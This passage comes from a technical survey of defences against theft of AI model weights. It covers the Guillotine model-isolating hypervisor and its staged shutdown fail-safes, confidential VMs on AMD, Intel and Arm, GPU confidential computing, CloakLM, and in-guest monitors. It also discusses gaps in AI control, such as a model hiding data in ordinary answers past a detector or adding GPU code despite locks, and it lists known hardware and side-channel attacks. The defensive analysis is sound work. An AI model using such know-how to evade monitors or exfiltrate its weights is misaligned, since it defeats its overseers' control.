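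The processor would have two kinds of core. Hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor, and model cores run only the model's software once the machine has started. Each kind has its own caches and main memory, and no wiring connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, inspect or change its registers, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off. It can also read and write a model core's memory, but only while that core is paused.

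Guillotine still locks code pages. After loading the software, a hypervisor core sets the model core's memory management unit, which translates addresses, so that the model can't modify existing executable pages or create new ones. The unit only has to store where the approved code begins and ends, which Mickens and colleagues consider cheap to build. They compare it to Apple's protection for its kernels. The hypervisor cores lock their own code the same way.

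Mickens and colleagues leave EPT out of Guillotine because, in an ordinary server, it mainly divides memory that guests and the hypervisor share. Guillotine's wiring separates guest memory from hypervisor memory instead. Leaving out EPT removes its complicated tables and the risk that a mistake in them exposes the hypervisor. It also lets software on the model core run its own operating system and handle its own interrupts without help from the hypervisor.

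A model core has to go through a hypervisor core to use a GPU. It writes each request into a small shared region of memory and interrupts the hypervisor core, which examines the request, passes it to the GPU if it looks reasonable and puts the result back in the shared region. Network and storage requests work the same way. The hypervisor can therefore record everything that goes in or out, and hardware limits the rate of interrupts so that a model can't overwhelm the hypervisor with requests.

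#### Physical fail-safes

If something goes wrong, Guillotine can restrict the model in stages. The names are those of Mickens and colleagues:

1. Standard: the model uses its approved connections normally.
2. Probation: the hypervisor limits the model's inputs or outputs, or logs more of them.
3. Severed: the model loses all its connections, but its cores stay on so that investigators can examine them.
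4. Offline: the machine powers down, and switches physically disconnect its network and power cables.
5. Decapitation: the switches damage the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the machine and the infrastructure around it.

The hypervisor can move to a stricter level by itself but can't move to a looser one. Seven administrators share control of the machine. Any three can tighten the restrictions, but at least five must agree to loosen them. This makes it hard for a model to get its restrictions loosened by persuading a few people. However, three malicious or deceived administrators can take the service offline and keep it there, because the other four don't have the five votes needed to restore it.

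The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console exchange regular signals. The machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor detects a serious internal error.

Cutting the cables would stop a theft in progress, but it wouldn't recover weights that have already left. On a fast connection, the theft could finish before anyone raised the alarm, so the switches would be far more useful alongside a tight cap on outgoing traffic.

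#### What is missing

Guillotine, a design from a workshop paper, cannot run on current servers because it needs processors with new cores, private connections and tamper-resistant packaging. Mickens and colleagues report no implementation or measurements, so its overhead is unknown.

Routing GPU commands through another core could slow a model noticeably. If Guillotine's routing added five microseconds per command, each step of the small model in the B200 tests would take about a fifth longer. Batching the commands would reduce the delay, but the hypervisor would then have to examine larger and more complicated requests.

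It is also unclear how the hypervisor would decide whether a GPU request is reasonable. The lock on executable pages applies to the model cores, but the GPU runs separate programs from its own memory. If a model could submit a new GPU program through an approved connection, it could add code despite the lock. The hypervisor could accept GPU programs only from a signed list, but Mickens and colleagues don't work out such a rule.

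The hypervisor cores would presumably have to run the GPU driver, since only they can communicate with the GPU. That conflicts with the aim of keeping the hypervisor small and formally verified. Mickens and colleagues cite seL4 and mC2 as verified systems, but a modern GPU driver is far larger than either, and GPUBreach reached a host through bugs in a GPU driver.

Mickens and colleagues mention stopping model cores from reading or changing pages that contain weights, but they describe locks in detail only for executable pages. A similar lock could make weights read-only, but blocking reads would work only if the GPU did all the calculations and the model cores never had to handle the weights.

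The largest gap is the misbehaviour detector. Guillotine gives a detector access to the model's inputs, outputs and internal state, then acts on the result. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and include it in the trusted computing base. They suggest filters for prompts and answers, or methods that watch and alter the model's internal calculations, but test none of them. If the detector misses a model that hides data in ordinary answers, the hypervisor will pass those answers through an approved connection.

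Vercel notes that an AI agent in one of today's sandboxes doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked even one network path. Guillotine should make such paths easier to find, since the model's only connections are mediated. But every useful service needs at least one way to send answers out, and someone has to decide what may pass through it.

*Airlock* (2026) pursues a similar separation without a new kind of processor, by running the agent and its supervisor in two confidential virtual machines.

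## Confidential virtual machines and monitors inside them

In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware protects memory from the hypervisor and the rest of the host. The hypervisor still starts the machine, schedules it and supplies its memory, but it cannot read private pages or change them undetected. A model owner who rents servers therefore doesn't have to trust the provider's hypervisor or many of the provider's staff. This protection does nothing against an intruder already inside the virtual machine, and it makes that intruder harder to detect from outside.

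AMD, Intel and Arm each take the permission check away from the hypervisor in a different way.

### AMD SEV-SNP

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, describes how SEV-SNP combines encryption with a check on who owns each page. A security processor on the chip generates a key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller uses it to encrypt data on its way to main memory. Data in the processor's caches and registers stays in plaintext. A hypervisor that reads a page of weights gets only ciphertext, and it never has the key.

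Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping pages, because the hypervisor still controls the nested page tables. It could restore an old copy of a page, or map an address to a different page, without decrypting anything. SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the guest-physical address where it belongs and whether the guest has accepted it. The entries for the 70 GB model would take up about 273 MB.

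Suppose a page of weights belongs at guest-physical address A, and the hypervisor stores it in physical page X:

1. The hypervisor assigns X to the guest at address A. The instruction for this always marks the page as not yet accepted.
2. The guest accepts the page, using an instruction that the hypervisor can't run on its behalf.
3. When the guest reads a weight, the processor translates the address through the guest's tables and the nested page tables, and arrives at X.
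4. The processor looks up X in the reverse map table. It completes the read only if the owner and address match and the guest has accepted the page.

If the hypervisor later redirects A to another page, Y, the processor raises an exception inside the guest because the guest has not accepted Y. The guest should then shut down, because if it accepted Y at the same address, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at any time.

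The processor also checks the hypervisor's writes against the table and blocks any to the guest's private pages. It allows reads because they return only ciphertext. The IOMMU checks the table too, which normally keeps devices out of private memory. To exchange data with a device, the guest uses shared pages that have none of this protection, so it has to encrypt anything secret before putting it in them.

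### Intel TDX

TDX relies more on software. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, contrast AMD's hardware checks with the TDX module, a privileged program that comes between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machine. The module controls the guest's private memory as follows:

1. The hypervisor offers a free page and asks the module to map it at a particular guest-physical address.
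2. The module checks its own records to make sure that the page is not in use, then adds it to a private set of extended page tables that the hypervisor can't edit.
3. The guest accepts the page.
4. On later accesses, the processor translates the address through the private tables, and the memory hardware decrypts the data with that virtual machine's key.

The hypervisor keeps an ordinary EPT for pages the guest chooses to share, but only the TDX module can write the entries that hold the permissions for private pages.

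Intel TDX relies on a software module, which adds that module's code to the trusted computing base. Weerasena and colleagues report that a Google security review of TDX identified 81 possible ways to attack it and confirmed 10 flaws. AMD's design also depends on firmware that runs on its security processor. Three researchers, one of whom works for AMD, checked a mathematical model of AMD's design against security properties. Such a check can reveal mistakes in the specification, but not bugs in the firmware that implements it.

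### Arm CCA

Qu and colleagues explain that Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divides the machine into four "worlds". The hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines run in the Normal world, and confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, run in the Realm world. Other trusted services run in the Secure world, and the firmware that switches between worlds runs in the Root world. The granule protection table records which world each physical page belongs to.

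1. When a realm reads a weight, the processor first translates the address through the realm's own page tables.
2. It then uses a second set of tables, which the Realm Management Monitor maintains. This monitor manages realms from a more privileged level of the Realm world.
3. The processor looks up the resulting page in the granule protection table. If the current world may use the page, the access succeeds. Otherwise the processor raises a fault.

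A hypervisor in the Normal world therefore can't read even the ciphertext of a realm's page. But the table records only which world a page belongs to, not which realm, so the monitor has to use its own tables to isolate realms from each other.

| | SEV-SNP | TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the second-stage tables for private memory | The hypervisor | The TDX module | The Realm Management Monitor |
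| What keeps the hypervisor from misusing pages | The reverse map table | The module's ownership records and private tables | The granule protection table |
| Memory encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Releasing the key that decrypts the weights

As with measured boot, the owner's key server releases the weight key only after checking a signed report. For a confidential virtual machine, the report covers the guest itself. With SEV-SNP, the process works like this:

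1. The owner works out in advance what measurement the approved virtual machine should produce.
2. As the hypervisor loads the guest's first pages, the security processor updates the measurement for each one. The new value is

   *D*ₙ = SHA-384(*D*ₙ₋₁, SHA-384(page *n*), address, page type, permissions)

   where *D*ₙ₋₁ is the previous value. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final result.
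3. The guest creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. It asks for an attestation report that includes a hash of the public key and a random number from the owner's key server.
4. The security processor signs the report with a key that depends on the chip and its firmware version.
5. The key server checks the signature, measurement, random number and firmware version, and makes sure that debugging is off.
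6. It encrypts the weight key with the guest's public key and sends it. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report, and the hash of the public key stops them from passing off a genuine machine's report as their own. Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the guest before the third step could still make it use a key they control.

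The owner can also sign the expected measurement and supply it before launch. The security processor then won't start a guest whose measurement doesn't match. Without this, a modified guest could run before the key server rejected its report.

TDX uses one register for the initial measurement and four more for later stages of startup. A small isolated program on the same server, called a quoting enclave, signs the final report. Weerasena and colleagues describe the signing key as a global key that Intel manages. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed and convincing account, in which the enclave creates a key locally and a certificate chain links it to Intel.

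Eisoldt and colleagues note that SEV-SNP typically measures only the virtual firmware, though measured direct boot adds the kernel, the initial disk image and the startup options. Anything that loads later, such as the inference program, needs its own check. For example, the measured kernel can verify the disk's contents as it reads them.

All the major cloud providers in Eisoldt and colleagues' study kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and some also intervened in attestation. If the provider supplies the firmware and also checks the attestation report, the model owner still has to trust the provider. An owner who wants to avoid this needs firmware whose measurement they can reproduce and a key server outside the provider's control.

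### Extending the protection to a GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation. The GPU has to be paired with a confidential virtual machine, and most of its memory becomes a "compute protected region" that the host can't read. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how this works on an H100 by modifying the open parts of NVIDIA's software and recording what they did. The path for weights looks like this:

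1. The GPU checks the signatures on its firmware as it starts. The driver in the guest and a processor on the GPU then agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it.
2. The guest checks the GPU's own attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records, against reference values that NVIDIA publishes.
3. The guest encrypts the weights and places them in a staging buffer, an area of shared memory that the GPU can reach.
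4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA, decrypts it, checks that nothing has altered it and writes the plaintext to the protected region.
5. The GPU's compute units read the weights from there. Once they use the protected region, the GPU blocks their access to memory outside it.

Gu and colleagues partly inferred the third and fourth steps, because the CUDA software that moves the weights is closed source. They deduced its behaviour from the keys it requested and the rest of the design.

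The PCIe firewall stops the host from bypassing this path. To test it, the researchers read all 16 MB of the H100's control-register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned data. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so it's unclear whether any of the 1,042 are useful to an attacker.

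The analysis found leaks in the messages that coordinate the work, but it did not recover any weights:

- Commands between the driver and the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but their headers were not. A hostile host could follow the traffic and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.
- Large transfers through that processor took noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.
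- The driver signed its requests to erase GPU memory but did not encrypt them. The signals that reported completion had no protection, so the host could tamper with them.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. Newer drivers create separate keys for the erase requests, but the encryption key was still unused when the researchers looked. They recommend also encrypting the headers and hiding timing differences.

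### Are weights in GPU memory encrypted?

Confidential CPUs encrypt main memory, but Hopper GPUs do not encrypt theirs, even in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues state that code and data have to be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU uses them. Jain and colleagues report that the hardware in both Hopper and Blackwell controls who may read GPU memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. They attribute the lack of encryption to speed, because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model.

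| GPU generation | Weights in GPU memory | CPU–GPU transfers in confidential mode | GPU–GPU transfers over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere and earlier | Plaintext, with no protected region | No confidential mode | No confidential mode |
| Hopper | Plaintext, with access control | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Plaintext, with access control | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted |
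| Rubin | Unclear | Encrypted | Encrypted |

The Hopper row is the most certain, because Gu and colleagues studied that hardware directly. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted without distinguishing between GPU generations, but Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA presentation that rules out NVLink encryption on Hopper. For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown from NVLink encryption on B200s. For Rubin, Jain and colleagues describe a protected domain that covers a whole rack, but that description does not establish whether the memory itself is encrypted.

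Access control is enough against software on the host. It would not stop someone who could read the memory chips directly, though Gu and colleagues consider this very difficult and see a high risk of destroying the chip.

A future design called Trusted I/O would let the GPU read the guest's private memory over an encrypted PCIe link, without a staging buffer. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers, according to the notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

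### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues respond to the plaintext in GPU memory by scrambling its layout. Their system, CloakLM, doesn't encrypt the weights. It tries to make a stolen copy of the memory too disordered to reassemble, using three methods:

1. It fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over the link.
2. It loads the model's layers in random order.
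3. It scatters each layer across random physical pages and can move them again during service. The GPU's page tables still give the inference code an orderly view.

The researchers tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs, which have no confidential mode, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CloakLM reduced the share of the address range backed by neighbouring physical pages from 91.41% to 2.38%. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it.

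A separate test used an emulation of the Hermes attack on PCIe traffic, because the real attack needs special hardware. Loading the layers in random order reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy of a two-way image classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the time per token, but the dummy traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 77 seconds for the 70 GB model. It also increased the time to steal 48 GB over PCIe from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. At that rate, stealing the 70 GB model would take about 12 minutes, so the delay helps only if somebody notices the theft quickly.

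The results on memory dumps probably overstate the protection. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages of 2 MB, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, too many to try. But an attacker might match pages by their contents, especially if the model is a modified version of a public one. NVIDIA GPUs also keep their page tables in GPU memory, so a complete dump could contain the map needed to put the pages back in order. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read that map, and they trust the host. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

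### The hypervisor can no longer watch the guest

On an ordinary server, a trusted hypervisor can search the guest's memory for a rootkit, hash the weights and block writes to them. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor's attempts to read that memory return only ciphertext or cause a fault, so the protection that keeps the provider out also protects an intruder in the guest kernel.

On AMD's hardware, the hypervisor still fills in the nested page tables, so it can make a page of weights read-only for the guest. But it can't check what the page contains, and the owner can't rely on the restriction because an untrusted hypervisor can remove it. Under TDX and Arm CCA, the hypervisor doesn't control the page tables for private memory.

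A model owner who wants to protect the weights from both the host and the guest kernel therefore needs a monitor that neither can tamper with. The monitor can run inside the confidential virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the guest kernel, or in the trusted software beneath the virtual machine.

### AMD's privilege levels

SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. Each entry in the reverse map table holds separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. When the guest accepts a page, level 0 gets full access and the others get none. A level can then grant permissions to less privileged levels, but never more than it has itself.

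A small program called a secure VM service module usually runs at level 0, with Linux at a less privileged level. This allows the page locks from earlier sections to work without a trusted hypervisor. After the weights load, the module could hash them and remove write permission from the less privileged levels. A compromised Linux kernel could not restore that permission. If the hypervisor tried to restore it by reassigning the page, the processor would mark the page as not accepted, and the guest's next access would fail.

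Reads are still a problem, because a level that runs both the inference program and its kernel must be able to read the weights. The hypervisor also decides when each level runs, so it can keep the module from running. A flag lets Linux detect that the module has not handled a request, but it can't force the hypervisor to run the module.

Mao and Chang (2026) review several systems that use these levels in *PS-UIE*. SVSM-KMS protects the logic that manages encryption keys. VMPL-KMI measures kernel modules as they load and locks their code and constant data, much as LVBS does on Hyper-V. The systems they review protect keys, kernels and programs, but none is designed specifically for model weights.

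### 00SEVen

00SEVen uses level 0 to inspect the guest. Its agent runs in the same virtual machine as the Linux kernel, but the kernel can't read or change the agent's memory. The machine's owner connects to the agent remotely to list processes or check the system call table for changes. Like ordinary introspection tools, the agent uses LibVMI.

Qu and colleagues, who built the competing RealmEye, identify three limits of 00SEVen. It needs AMD's privilege levels, so it can't run on Arm CCA. It relies on a table of kernel addresses from outside the agent, and false addresses could make it read the wrong data. A hostile hypervisor that knows when a scan is coming could also warn a rootkit to hide.

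### PS-UIE

PS-UIE controls which user programs may run, using one component in the Linux kernel and another at level 0. The kernel component intercepts requests to start a program, map a file as executable, or add execute permission to existing memory. It sends the details to the level 0 component, which hashes the code and compares the result with a signed policy before approving or refusing the request.

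On an AI server, this could prevent an intruder from starting a second inference program or loading an unapproved library. PS-UIE also keeps a log that the owner can verify remotely, which extends attestation evidence beyond startup. It rejects old policies, so an attacker can't bring back one that approved a vulnerable library.

Checking every request at level 0 takes time because the processor must switch levels. The kernel component can therefore reject obvious mismatches itself, but it can never approve a request. Mao and Chang built a working version on AMD hardware and judged the overhead acceptable in tests with small benchmarks and typical workloads.

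The main weakness is that the Linux kernel has to report the requests. An intruder who controls the kernel could presumably make code executable without telling level 0, unless level 0 also used its own execute permissions to block unapproved pages. Python scripts and code compiled during service are a problem for PS-UIE, as they are for page locks, because they are not executable files with approved hashes.

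### RealmEye

RealmEye puts the monitor outside the confidential virtual machine, in Arm's Realm Management Monitor. Nothing has to run inside the guest, and the guest kernel has no access to the monitoring code. A scan works like this:

1. The owner sends a request, which the untrusted hypervisor passes to the monitor.
2. The monitor pauses the virtual machine so that its memory doesn't change during the scan.
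3. It reads the guest's registers and page tables and locates the kernel's data from there, starting from a register that the processor maintains. It doesn't need an outside list of addresses.
4. It encrypts the results and returns them through the hypervisor, which can withhold them but can't read them or change them undetected.

RealmEye can also trap reads and writes to chosen pages. It has a mode in which the monitor schedules the scans, to keep the hypervisor from warning a rootkit. These scans begin during the ordinary calls that run the virtual machine, so the hypervisor can't detect which calls include a scan.

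In the team's simulator tests, a scan's overhead rose in proportion to the number of basic operations, which makes it predictable. However, a simulator can't measure how long a scan takes on a real server. The approach adds code to the Realm Management Monitor, which every realm on the machine has to trust. A model owner would need a provider willing to install the modified monitor, and would have to verify the monitor through attestation.

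00SEVen and RealmEye inspect the guest's main memory, and PS-UIE checks programs on the CPU. None of the three inspects the weights in GPU memory. They could detect or stop an intruder before it reaches the GPU, but if they miss a compromised guest kernel, that kernel could still use the GPU driver to copy the weights.

### Known attacks on confidential computing

#### Physical access to memory

BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.Fail broke protections of current confidential computing designs by interfering with memory hardware. Asad and colleagues say that such attacks need physical possession of the running machine and specialised equipment. BadRAM made two addresses point to the same memory. AMD responded by adding a firmware check for this at startup, and the machine's attestation report shows whether the check finished. The owner's key server can refuse machines that haven't completed it.

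AMD otherwise treats invasive physical attacks as outside SEV-SNP's scope. The company that runs the untrusted hypervisor usually also owns the building, so cloud customers have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware even though they assume it might tamper with the software.

#### Forged attestation

Researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. The attack used only software. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version on an affected chip and trick a key server into sending the weight key to an unprotected machine. AMD patched the first flaw in the chain, but any secret already extracted remains compromised. For valuable weights, the simplest policy is to reject reports from Milan processors.

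#### Patterns in encrypted memory

SEV-SNP encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext each time. A hostile hypervisor could watch the ciphertext for changes and learn about data that the guest repeatedly rewrites. Newer AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and the owner can require this at launch. The weakness probably matters less for weights, which stay the same while the model is in use, than for encryption keys or the intermediate results of users' requests.

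#### Weights recovered through a side channel

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025), Spielman, Oswald and colleagues recovered weights from a small neural network inside SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The attacker needed administrator control of the host and the ability to send chosen inputs to the network. The attack exploited mathematical functions whose code takes different paths depending on the input.

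The network had 11 inputs, and its first layer had 1,200 weights and biases. The attack recovered all 1,200 with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries for each, or 24,000 in total. It recovered only partial information from deeper layers, and only in some cases.

Large language models are much harder targets. Even if the attack worked on every layer, extracting 70 billion weights at 20 queries each would take 1.4 trillion queries. The attack also relied on sending the model arbitrarily large numbers, whereas users send a language model text. Spielman and colleagues demonstrated the technique only on SGX. They expect it to carry over to AMD SEV and Intel TDX, where other researchers have shown that a hostile host can also follow a program instruction by instruction.

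Intel expects developers to avoid code whose memory accesses depend on secrets. It also offers AEX-Notify, an optional feature that blocks this instruction-by-instruction tracking on recent processors, though information can still leak through page faults. Mathematical code that always follows the same path would remove the particular leak that Spielman and colleagues used.

#### A compromised guest

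An attacker who takes over the guest kernel doesn't need any of these techniques. SEV-SNP, TDX and Arm CCA all protect the virtual machine as a unit, so by default its kernel can read everything inside. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

The attacker needs only an ordinary software flaw they can reach, perhaps through the network or a malicious package. Asad and colleagues place such flaws outside SEV-SNP's scope. Attestation doesn't reveal the break-in either.
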